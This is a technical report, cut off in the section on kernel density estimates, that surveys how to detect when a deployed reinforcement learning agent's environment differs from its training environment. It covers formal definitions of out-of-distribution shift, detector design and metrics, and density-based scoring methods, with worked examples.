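# Measuring Whether a Deployed Environment Resembles the Training One in Reinforcement Learning

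## The monitoring problem and its basic terms

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers often train the agent in a simulator and then use it elsewhere, such as on a physical robot. Good results in training are a guide to performance in the new environment only to the extent that it resembles the training one. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of judging that resemblance from the data the agent produces while it works.

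A weakened knee motor in a legged robot delivers less torque than the agent commands. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) models this fault by giving each joint a health number between 0 and 1 and multiplying the commanded action by it. If the health is 0.5 and the agent commands a torque of 10 newton-metres, the joint delivers 5. Ordinary causes have a similar effect. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists falling battery voltage, which lowers a motor's maximum torque, along with wear and with friction values that are hard to measure and drift over time.

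Small changes in the environment can substantially reduce an agent's reward. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) raised gravity for a simulated hopping robot from 9.8 to at most 10.5 without changing the agent, and its average reward fell from 2,678 to 1,474.

At each step, a monitor on the walking robot records the state $s_t$ (joint angles, speeds and body tilt), the commanded action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. It does not measure the motor's health, and it may not record the executed action either. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses a log of commanded actions, which may differ from the executed ones if an actuator is faulty.

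The fault still affects that record. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to estimate each joint's health from the last ten steps of observations and commands, and fed the estimate to the agent. In tests with weakened joints on Cassie, a two-legged robot walking on flat ground, an agent trained without faults averaged a return of 14.89. An agent trained with weakened joints but given no health estimate averaged 16.86, and the agent with the estimate averaged 52.14. The tests were run in simulation with three random seeds, but the gap between the last two figures is hard to explain unless states and commands carry a good deal of information about the motors.

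A deployed agent's reward is often not recorded. Vamplew and Foale (2026) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that a conventional agent does not need reward once it has stopped learning, and that computing it can take equipment that exists only where the training took place. Robots that learned to fold clothes or handle fluids relied on thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to compute their rewards. Simulators compute rewards from internal variables that no physical robot can read. Video games and online trading are exceptions, because the same reward mechanism is available after release, and a monitor could check whether the reward falls. *Position* (2026) argues that agents with such a signal should go on learning from it. That is a different problem, because the agent would change over time, and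 this report assumes a frozen agent unless stated otherwise.

### The environment as a Markov decision process

The standard formal model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), written $\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, R, \rho, \gamma)$. Its parts are:

- $S$ and $A$, the sets of possible states and actions;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
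- $R(s, a)$, the reward function;
- $\rho(s)$, the starting distribution, from which the first state comes;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Real sensors seldom capture enough of the state for this to hold, so Aljalbout and colleagues start from a more general model that represents observations separately from states. This model reduces to an MDP when the sensors give the full state without noise.

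$P_{\text{train}}$ denotes the transition kernel of the training environment and $P_{\text{deploy}}$ that of the deployed one. If all joints share a constant health $h$, the weak knee can be described by $P_{\text{deploy}}(s' \mid s, a) = P_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, h a)$. The physics is the same, but each command has the effect that a smaller command had in training.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of each action in each state. Training aims at a policy with a high expected discounted return,

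$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

How good a policy is depends on where it takes the agent, and the occupancy describes exactly that. In the discounted form found in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), it is

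$$d^{\pi}(s, a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\right],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, at step $t$, an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The occupancy is therefore the discounted frequency of that pair. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the occupancy a policy's "footprint", which is a fair image so long as one remembers that the ground matters too. The probabilities in the formula depend on $P$ and $\rho$ as well as on $\pi$, so the same policy has one occupancy in the simulator and another on the robot with the weak knee. Return is a weighted sum over the occupancy: $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ equals $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a) R(s,a)$. In practice, detectors work from logs in which every step counts once,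 and so they estimate an undiscounted version of the same thing.

### Which parts of a trajectory can change

A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ is one run of the agent. Its probability in training is a product with one factor for each thing that happens:

$$p_{\text{train}}(\tau) = \rho_{\text{train}}(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

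The environment supplies the starting state and every next state, and the policy supplies the actions. At deployment the policy is frozen, so if one divides the probability of the same trajectory in the deployed environment by its probability in training, the policy terms cancel:

$$\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{train}}(\tau)} = \frac{\rho_{\text{deploy}}(s_0)}{\rho_{\text{train}}(s_0)} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

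Only two terms are left that can differ between training and deployment. The starting distribution can differ, for example when someone sets the robot down on a slope that the simulator never contained. The transition kernel can differ because friction or gravity has changed or a motor is weak. The reward function is not one of these terms, so a monitor that has only states and actions cannot detect that the task has changed.

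How far a transition ratio is from 1 depends on the policy's actions. Suppose that, in training, a joint's speed changes by 0.1 times the executed torque, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a commanded torque of 10, the expected change is 1.0 in training but 0.5 if the motor's health is 0.5. That difference is 2.5 standard deviations, so a handful of such steps would be enough to detect the weak motor. At a commanded torque of 1, the expected changes are 0.1 and 0.05, which differ by only 0.25 standard deviations and are hard to tell apart. If the policy never commands any torque, the ratio is exactly 1 however weak the motor is.

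A faulty sensor is harder to place in the formula. The policy's rule is unchanged, but the policy now applies it to a reading that differs from the true state, so the action probabilities given the true state shift. The monitor has only the readings, and in terms of those the policy factor stays the same while the fault changes how one reading follows another. Researchers' definitions of OOD differ on whether to include sensor faults.

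### The agent shapes its own data

An agent's actions partly determine its later inputs, whereas the test pictures in an image classification benchmark are collected in advance, and the classifier's answer to one has no influence on the next. For example, a weak knee lets a robot's body sag. The policy responds to the lower posture by commanding a correction, but the weak joint carries out only half of it, and a few steps later the robot is in a crouch that it never entered in training. According to the textbook *Physical AI* (2026), closed-loop operation amplifies any gap between simulator and reality. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports compounding errors of this kind in robot hands once the policy reaches states where its training no longer helps.

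A monitor's successive samples are not independent. A single stumble can raise the readings for dozens of steps, so a 1,000-step run provides much less evidence than 1,000 separate one-step runs. The distribution of samples also changes during a healthy run (a spacecraft's approach looks different from its landing, for example), and it changes further once a fault has pushed the agent off its usual path.

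Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) had to simulate different faults in different ways for *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors. They could simulate sensor noise by editing the readings in a stored recording of a healthy run. But they had to introduce a stuck engine fault on a simulated lunar lander during the flight, because the wrong thrust changes the craft's path and therefore every later state and action. Changing only the actions in an old recording would have produced a flight that could not have happened.

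Because occupancy depends on both the policy and the transition kernel, an unusual state doesn't prove that the environment has changed. If an operator installs a new policy, the robot may visit new states even though its physics is the same.

### Why the agent gives no warning

A standard policy network has no built-in way to signal that a situation is unfamiliar. It maps any vector of numbers to an action, or to action probabilities that sum to 1, whether or not the vector resembles anything from training, and it makes no prediction of the next state that could turn out wrong. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe learned policies in unfamiliar situations as prone to unpredictable outputs "without signalizing any uncertainty". Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking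 Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, credit Sedlmeier and colleagues with the first practical detector for RL, which used the agent's uncertainty about its own actions as a warning signal. Haider and colleagues object that the method works only for agents that learn a value for each action, and that it was tested on just two kinds of disturbance. The weak motor shows a more basic limit. Because $\pi(a \mid s)$ depends only on the current state, the agent is as confident in a familiar state with a failing motor as with a sound one, and its confidence can drop only after the fault has led it into an unfamiliar state. The health estimator of Zhang and colleagues does better because its designers trained it on simulated weak joints, but this helps only with faults that someone anticipated.

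### The parts of a detector

The agent does not signal when its environment differs from the one it was trained in, so engineers attach a separate program that does. Most of these detectors have the same four parts, which appear in order in the procedure of Haider and colleagues.

The first is a training record, a set of fault-free trajectories that the finished policy produces in the training environment. This is usually not the data the policy learned from. In their benchmark, Mittag and colleagues trained the lander's policy for 210,000 steps, then froze it and ran it for thirty new episodes of at most 500 steps each to fit the detectors.

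The second part is the score, a number for each state, transition or window of steps. A higher score means less resemblance to training. Haider and colleagues fit a dynamics model to the record. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and each transition is scored by how far the observed next state lies from the prediction. A score used during operation must be causal, meaning that it depends only on the past and the transition just observed.

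The engineers then choose a threshold using fault-free data that they held back when fitting the score. A model fits the data used to build it more closely than new data, so a threshold chosen from that data would be too low and would set off the alarm on healthy runs. The last part is the alarm itself, which goes off when the score reaches the threshold.

A small invented example shows how to grade the result. The motor weakens at step 7 of a ten-step run, and the detector produces these scores:

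| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | sound | sound | sound | sound | sound | sound | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD item scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution (ID) item. The 4 weak steps and 6 sound ones here make 24 pairs, and the weak step scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This example takes the sound steps from the same run as the weak ones, which is risky when scores drift upwards even in fault-free runs. Newer studies therefore compare each score with one from a fault-free run at the same time step.

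AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so, as Nasvytis and colleagues point out, it gives no rule for when to raise an alarm. Choosing a threshold requires two more numbers. The false alarm rate is the fraction of fault-free steps on which the detector raises an alarm. Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset of the change to the first alarm. In the example, the AUROC is 0.875 whatever the threshold, but these two numbers vary. A threshold of 0.8 gives no false alarms and a delay of 3 steps. Lowering it to 0.55 shortens the delay to 2 steps but raises a false alarm at step 3, for a false alarm rate of 1 in 6. Detecting the fault as soon as it begins, at step 7, requires a threshold of 0.35 or lower, and at 0.35 the detector raises false alarms on 2 of the 6 fault-free steps.

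Published detection delays need some care to interpret because a detector can miss a fault altogether. Nasvytis and colleagues record a miss as a delay of the full episode length, so an average close to that length means the detector hardly ever fired.

A false alarm rate depends on whether alarms are counted by time step or by episode. Danesh and Fern counted by time step. Their early detectors caught changes within about five to seven steps on average, but raised alarms on 9 to 18 per cent of fault-free steps, which they judged far too high for practical use. At 10 per cent, a fault-free run of 1,000 steps contains about 100 steps with alarms. Nasvytis and colleagues count by episode, and set their threshold so that about 1 per cent of fault-free episodes trigger an alarm. The two rates can differ widely for the same detector. One that fires on exactly one step of every fault-free 200-step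 episode has a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent by step and 100 per cent by episode.

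## Definitions of an out-of-distribution environment

Counting false alarms and missed faults requires a rule for which steps are OOD. The rule is fairly simple in image classification, where a picture is OOD if it shows a kind of object missing from the training classes. RL has no such list of classes. As Haider and colleagues pointed out in 2023, many different policies can be equally good in the same situation, so there is no single correct answer to test against. Researchers have proposed several substitute definitions, which differ in how they treat sensor faults and other cases.

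### Changes to parts of the decision process

*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal, sorts changes by the part of the MDP they alter. Its example is a driverless warehouse vehicle facing hazards absent from training, such as human workers on the floor, a changed layout, an unusual starting position, malfunctions and noisy sensors. The paper traces each hazard to one or two components of the MDP. This helps an engineer locate a change, but it gives no rule for which changes a monitor should report.

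Haider and colleagues (2023) define in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) samples using an operation $\Gamma$ that takes an MDP and returns an altered one. Samples from the training process $\mathcal{M}_{\text{train}}$ are ID, and samples from $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\text{train}})$ are OOD if $\Gamma$ is a semantic perturbation. In classification, "semantic" refers to what a picture shows, as opposed to how noisy or dark it is. For an MDP, Haider and colleagues require that the perturbation change the transition function, for instance by changing the physics. Faults in executing an action, such as a weak knee motor, therefore count as semantic perturbations. Sensor noise does not, and neither does a miscalibrated joint sensor, because these hide part of the state from the agent without changing the physics.

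This definition labels a sample by the process that generated it. A weak motor does not affect the data while the policy commands no torque, yet the transitions from those steps still count as OOD because they come from the altered process. An evaluation that uses these labels will penalize a detector for missing transitions that contain no information about the fault.

The definition also has to account for the size of a change. Haider and colleagues distinguish minor perturbations, where $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\text{train}}) \approx \mathcal{M}_{\text{train}}$, from severe ones, where $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\text{train}}) \neq \mathcal{M}_{\text{train}}$, and they expect an alarm only for severe ones. These conditions overlap, since an environment with 1 per cent more gravity satisfies both. Separating them requires a distance between MDPs and a tolerance, and the definition includes neither.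 In the experiments, minor perturbations changed a mass or an action by 1 per cent, and severe ones by up to 100 per cent. The researchers picked the severe settings by hand so that they visibly affected the policy without ruining it.

Haider and colleagues expected severe perturbations to hurt the policy and minor ones to leave it unharmed. As expected, the minor ones changed average reward by at most 1 per cent. The severe ones reduced reward by 15 per cent in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but by only 2 per cent in Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, because the Cartpole policy corrected for the disturbance. Their detector still separated the disturbed Cartpole steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.96. That is an excellent result if OOD means changed dynamics, but if it means a change that harms the agent, most of those alarms were unnecessary. Haider and colleagues acknowledge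 that an MDP could in theory change drastically without affecting reward, and they left such cases out.

### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that the 2023 definition has no term for corrupted observations, which much of the earlier work had studied. They also pointed out that corrupted observations and changed dynamics can occur together. In a heavy hailstorm, for example, ice distorts a self-driving car's camera images and makes the road slippery. Danesh and Fern had already separated sensor-injected from dynamics-injected anomalies, but nobody outside RL used those names.

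Nasvytis and colleagues therefore adapted terms from a survey of supervised learning, where each data point has an input $X$ and a label $Y$. There, a sensory anomaly changes the distribution of inputs but not of labels, and a semantic anomaly changes the distribution of labels. RL data have no labels, so the environment's dynamics take their place:

- A *sensory anomaly* changes the observations that the agent receives and leaves the dynamics unchanged.
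- A *semantic anomaly* changes the transition kernel $P(s' \mid s, a)$.
- *Generalized OOD detection* is the task of finding either.

In their simulations, sensory and semantic anomalies differ in when the simulator adds noise. For a sensory anomaly, the simulator computes the next state as usual and then adds noise to the copy that the agent sees, so the noise affects the true state only if the agent reacts to it. For a semantic anomaly, the simulator adds noise to the state before computing the next one, so the error carries over into later states. Neither category covers a new distribution of starting states or a new reward function.

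Terminology is still not settled, so comparing two papers requires comparing their formulas. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines sensory shift through transitions whose probability differs between development and run time, which is close to what Nasvytis and colleagues call semantic.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from everything that happens in one step: the state $s$, the observation $o$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. For the first step of an episode, the joint probability factorises as

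$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = \rho(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; \pi(a \mid o)\; P(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

A distributional shift requires a change in at least one of five factors: the starting distribution, the observation mechanism, the policy as implemented, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues use OOD for a change that occurs between training and deployment, and non-stationarity for one that occurs during continued interaction. They don't treat thin training data as a change in the environment, because an agent may enter a region that its data barely cover while all five factors stay the same.

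Mittag and colleagues similarly define a deployment broadly as OOD when any component of the loop between agent and environment differs from training. However, their experiments include only shifts that appear in the stream of observations, actions and transitions.

### Rarely visited states and changed environments

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) to include sparse training data as well as changes to the environment. It distinguishes two types. In state-based OOD, the agent is in a state where its policy is uncertain. The uncertainty can be epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it, as with a state the agent rarely met in training, or aleatoric, meaning that the environment is random there and more data would not help. In environment-based OOD, the states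 and actions look the same as before, but the transition or reward function has changed.

Their summary definition is that a transition is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Write $\hat P_{\text{train}}$ for the transition frequencies that the agent experienced in training. The corresponding condition, with a tolerance $\delta$, is

$$\Pr\left[\hat P_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\right] > \delta.$$

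Because $\hat P_{\text{train}}$ comes from a finite record, this condition can also pick up thin data. If the agent visited a cell twice and its move succeeded both times, the estimated success rate is 1, although the true rate may be 0.9. The condition ignores states that are random but well known, however, and Prashant and colleagues want to flag those too. They therefore replace it with

$$\Pr_{s' \sim P_{\text{deploy}}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_{\text{train}}}[s'] \neq s'\right] > \delta,$$

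which compares the next state that actually occurs with the one that training would lead one to expect. When states are discrete labels with no meaningful average, they suggest using the most frequent next state as the expected one.

A gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time, shows what this replacement does. Suppose that in training a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. On one icy cell, a move succeeds with probability 0.4, and the agent slides left or right with probability 0.3 each. Let $\delta = 0.3$.

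| Situation in deployment | Has the kernel changed? | Probability of an unexpected next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor, as in training | No | 0.1 | ID |
| Icy cell, as in training | No | 0.6 | OOD |
| Ordinary floor, moves now succeed half the time | Yes | 0.5 | OOD |
| Ordinary floor, failed moves now push the agent backwards | Yes | 0.1 | ID |
| Icy cell has dried out, moves always succeed | Yes | 0 | ID |

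The condition gets two of the five cases wrong by missing a changed kernel. It also gets the icy cell wrong under the summary definition, because the cell's probabilities are the same as in training. The condition uses only the training kernel's average or most frequent outcome, so it can miss a change that leaves this outcome in place. The problem is worse with continuous states. If the noise has a continuous distribution, the next state equals its expected value with probability zero, so the condition flags every noisy transition for any $\delta$ below 1. COTD, the detector that Prashant and colleagues built, is motivated by this condition but uses a more sensible rule. It avoids flagging every noisy transition by measuring how far the next state lies from a learned reconstruction and comparing that distance with the distances seen in the training environment.

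Flagging the icy cell is deliberate, and warning a robot near a drop that the outcome of its next move is uncertain could be useful. But the robot would get the same warning in the training environment, so the warning doesn't show whether the two environments match. An engineer could mark the icy cell on a map before deployment.

### The agent's own uncertainty

Other detectors use the agent's uncertainty as their score. One version trains several value networks, which estimate the return that the agent can expect from a state, and takes the variance of their answers. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data. Another version uses the entropy of the policy,

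$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when it picks all actions equally often.

Prashant and colleagues compare value variance with transition likelihood in four cases:

| Case | Value variance | Transition likelihood | Their correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High, so OOD | Low, so OOD | OOD |
| B | High, so OOD | High, so ID | ID |
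| C | Low, so ID | Low, so OOD | OOD |
| D | Low, so ID | High, so ID | ID |

In case C, the value networks agree but the transition is unlikely. They offer two explanations: the state is inherently random, or the environment has changed in a way that the networks, trained only in the old environment, cannot detect. In case B, the transition is normal but the networks disagree. They argue that this can happen only if a later transition belongs to case A, because a state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it, so disagreement about later states spreads to earlier ones. The agent is still in familiar states but may be heading towards unfamiliar ones.

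The last two columns of the table are identical. The table counts the transition-likelihood detector as correct in every case by construction, so it can't show that this detector is better. The explanation of case B also omits a simpler possibility, that networks can disagree about a state the agent visited often if training fitted it poorly. Case C contains the icy cell again, where the value networks' agreement may be justified.

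The two kinds of score still differ. Value variance and policy entropy measure how well training prepared a frozen agent for its current state, whatever the transition kernel is, so a changed environment affects them only if it leads the agent to unfamiliar states. This can happen often enough to make the scores useful. For example, in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered the physics of several simulated tasks and tested three uncertainty methods as detectors, of which ensembles of networks worked best.

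Prashant and colleagues found the same split when they tested the uncertainty-based detector from Sedlmeier and colleagues on four simulated tasks. When the environment was unchanged and the detector had to tell rarely visited, unpredictable states from familiar ones, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88. When the physics changed, it was between 0.38 and 0.67. The largest drop was on Ant, a four-legged robot, from 0.88 to 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

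*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) argues instead that any change in the dynamics changes the true value function by at least a proportional amount, so the variance of the value estimates is guaranteed to reveal it. The proof doesn't support this. It correctly shows that the change in values is at least some fraction of a quantity $G$, the difference between one step of value updating in the old environment and in the new one. But it then treats an upper bound of the form $G \leq c\,\lVert \phi - \phi_t \rVert$, where $\phi$ and $\phi_t$ are the physical parameters of the two environments, as a lower bound. One counterexample is a task that gives the same reward on every step, because its value function is the same under any dynamics. Even where the true values do change, the frozen agent's networks stay the same, so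 the variance of their estimates in a given state does too.

### One gridworld under each definition

Four variants of the same gridworld each change one thing. In the first, the agent starts in a corner that it never visited in training, where the floor is the same as everywhere else. In the second, moves succeed half the time instead of nine times out of ten. In the third, one sensor reading in five reports a neighbouring cell. In the fourth, the goal moves to a different corner, the agent's readings don't include the goal's position, and every episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The table applies each definition in its original wording.

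| Change | Haider and colleagues, 2023 | Nasvytis and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues | Agent's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New region | Not OOD | Neither sensory nor semantic | State-based | Starting distribution | Likely to rise |
| Slippery floors | OOD | Semantic | Environment-based | Transition dynamics | Same in each cell |
| Noisy sensor | Not OOD | Sensory | Environment-based | Observation mechanism | Same for each reading |
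| Changed reward | Not OOD | Neither sensory nor semantic | Environment-based | Reward mechanism | Same in each cell |

Only the slippery floors count as a change in the environment under all four definitions. The agent's uncertainty does not help detect this change, because the agent still takes its usual route through cells it knows well, only more slowly.

Whether the new region counts as a shift depends on how the agent got there. If the agent started in the same cell as in training and reached the corner through a rare run of failed moves, none of the five factors has changed, and Wibowo and colleagues would not call it a shift. Prashant and colleagues would still call it state-based OOD, but their condition may not detect it. A model that has learned how the floor behaves elsewhere will predict moves in the corner just as well, so the probability of an unexpected next state stays at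 0.1.

A noisy sensor changes the sequence of readings but not the floor. One wrong reading makes two predictions inaccurate, the prediction of that reading and the prediction of the next one. A detector that learns transitions from readings can therefore react to a fault that Haider and colleagues' 2023 definition excludes.

The changed reward is the hardest case for Prashant and colleagues. Their description of environment-based OOD includes changes to the reward function, but their condition contains only transitions, and they assume that each state has the same reward in training and deployment. In this gridworld, the frozen agent would walk to the old goal and produce the same log as in training.

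### Any difference, or only harmful ones

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe the strictest possible definition, in which anything the agent did not directly encounter in training is unknown, whether the unit is a state, a transition or a whole episode. They find it appealing for safety because it permits strict guarantees about behaviour, but it also rules out any generalisation. For example, if a box starts each episode at a random position on a table, practically every episode would be unknown, even in the training environment.

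A workable definition has to say which situations are similar enough to training, and there are at least seven ways to measure this. One can compare single states, whole trajectories, or the processes that generate them. One can also check whether only a parameter such as friction has changed, whether the situation has the same meaning, whether future reward is similar, or whether the task is similar. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, a robot arm that throws boxes instead of picking them up visits quite different states, even though the environment is unchanged. Similarity of future reward is the measure most closely related to harm, but the reward is usually unavailable in deployment.

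Their experiment with a robot arm shows that how much an environment differs from the training one can be a poor guide to how much harm results. A policy that had learned to move a box to a target ran for 100 episodes in the training environment and in each of five altered ones. They counted an episode as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

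| Environment | Episodes that reached the target | Safety-critical episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box moves on its own | 44 | 68 |

A perfect detector of differences would raise an alarm in all 100 episodes with the box near the edge, but nothing dangerous happened in 88 of them. Haider and colleagues list this perturbation as semantic, although it changes only where the box starts, and their 2023 definition would not count such a change. Harm can also be measured in more than one way. The heavy box led to 30 safety-critical episodes but only 18 failures, so in at least 12 episodes the robot dropped the box and still reached the target.

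A detector's measured performance depends on how OOD is defined. Haider and colleagues first labelled every step in an altered environment as OOD, and three detectors reached average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. They then counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough for the robot to prevent a dangerous drop by stopping. With a threshold that classified 99 per cent of normal validation data as normal, the same detectors caught 52 to 65 per cent of the preventable cases on average, with false alarm rates of 81 to 85 per cent.

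The argument for reporting only harmful differences is that operators will ignore a monitor that interrupts a robot whenever something harmless changes. However, harm depends on the policy and on which outcomes matter, as well as on the two environments. In Cartpole, for example, some severe disturbances barely affected the policy's return. Preventable harm also depends on the fallback: Haider and colleagues' "stop moving" fallback could have prevented only 27 of the 68 dangerous episodes with the moving box. A monitor without a reward signal can't observe harm directly, so it has to measure difference and rely on something else, such as a mathematical bound on lost return or tests in simulation, to judge whether the difference matters. If an engineer installs a better policy on the same robot, $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{deploy}}$ stay the same, but harm has to be judged again.

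## Scoring states by their density under a fitted distribution

A monitor without a reward signal can look for unfamiliar states. Engineers run the finished policy in the training environment, record the states it visits, and fit a probability distribution $\hat p$ to them. During deployment, the monitor gives each new state the score

$$z_t = -\log \hat p(s_t).$$

The score is low where the recorded states lie close together and high where there are few or none. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and each extra nat means the density is about 2.7 times lower.

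The fitted distribution estimates the policy's undiscounted occupancy in the training environment, so it has to be fitted to states recorded from the finished policy. States stored during learning include falls by early versions of the agent, and a distribution fitted to them would give falls a fairly high density. If the policy changes, the distribution has to be refitted to states recorded from the new one.

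### One Gaussian, or several

The simplest choice for $\hat p$ is a Gaussian with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the recorded states. For a state with $d$ readings, the score is

$$-\log \hat p(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Only the first term depends on the state. Twice that term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2(s)$, which measures how far a state lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data. Mittag and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ because a reading that hardly varies in training would otherwise make its inverse unstable.

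The covariance matters because readings can be correlated. Suppose the walking robot reports knee bend and body height, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The body sinks when the knee bends, so the correlation is $-0.9$. A bent knee with a low body, $(1, -1)$, has a squared distance of 1.05, while a bent knee with a high body, $(1, 1)$, has a squared distance of 20. Each reading is one standard deviation from its mean in both states, so the second state is unusual only because of how the readings are combined.

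A Gaussian has a single peak, which is a poor description of many machines. Take an arm that holds its shoulder near $-30$ or $+30$ degrees to load from one of two bins, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees around each position. A single Gaussian fitted to this record has its peak at 0 degrees, so an arm stuck halfway gets the lowest score of all. A mixture of $K$ Gaussians,

$$\hat p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

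with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, can put one component on each bin. Under the mixture, the stuck arm scores 17 nats more than an arm at either bin. The cost is the number of parameters. With 23 readings, each component has 23 means and 276 variances and covariances, so ten components have almost 3,000 numbers to estimate.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose the components by action. Their method, MDX, groups the recorded states by the action that the policy took and fits a Gaussian to each group. States in which a policy steers left usually resemble each other more than they resemble states in which it steers right, so a single ellipse fits each group better than it fits the whole record. The squared distance of a state from the group for action $c$ is

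$$D_c^2(s) = (x(s)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (x(s)-\mu_c),$$

where $x(s)$ is the vector that represents the state. For a video game this would normally be a set of features computed by a neural network, since raw screens have far too many pixels for a covariance matrix.

MDX uses the distance in a hypothesis test. If the Gaussian assumption holds, $D_c^2$ for a healthy state follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, so the threshold comes from a table. With eight readings, a threshold of 15.5 gives a 5 per cent false alarm rate per step. If the groups are not Gaussian, the actual rate may be quite different, so the 2024 paper adds a distribution-free version that uses conformal inference to set the threshold from the ranks of held-out scores.

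Another version guards against outliers in the training record. Suppose 95 of 100 recorded readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but five faulty ones are all 20. The fitted mean becomes 1 and the fitted standard deviation about 4.5, so a new reading of 8 is 1.6 standard deviations from the mean instead of 8. A robust estimate avoids this by using the most compact part of the data, typically the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

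The idea first appeared in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with experiments on Atari games. The 2024 study added classic control tasks and driving scenarios. Both use three kinds of abnormal state: random, adversarial (small changes calculated to mislead the policy) and OOD. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues criticised the early tests as unrealistically simple. Because the tests use only abnormal states, good results are little evidence that the method would detect a weak motor that leaves the states looking normal. MDX also needs a finite list of actions, so an engineer must divide a robot's continuous torques into classes before using it.

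### Kernel estimates

A kernel estimate does not assume a shape. It places a small bump $K$ of width $h$, the bandwidth, on each of the $n$ recorded states and adds them up:

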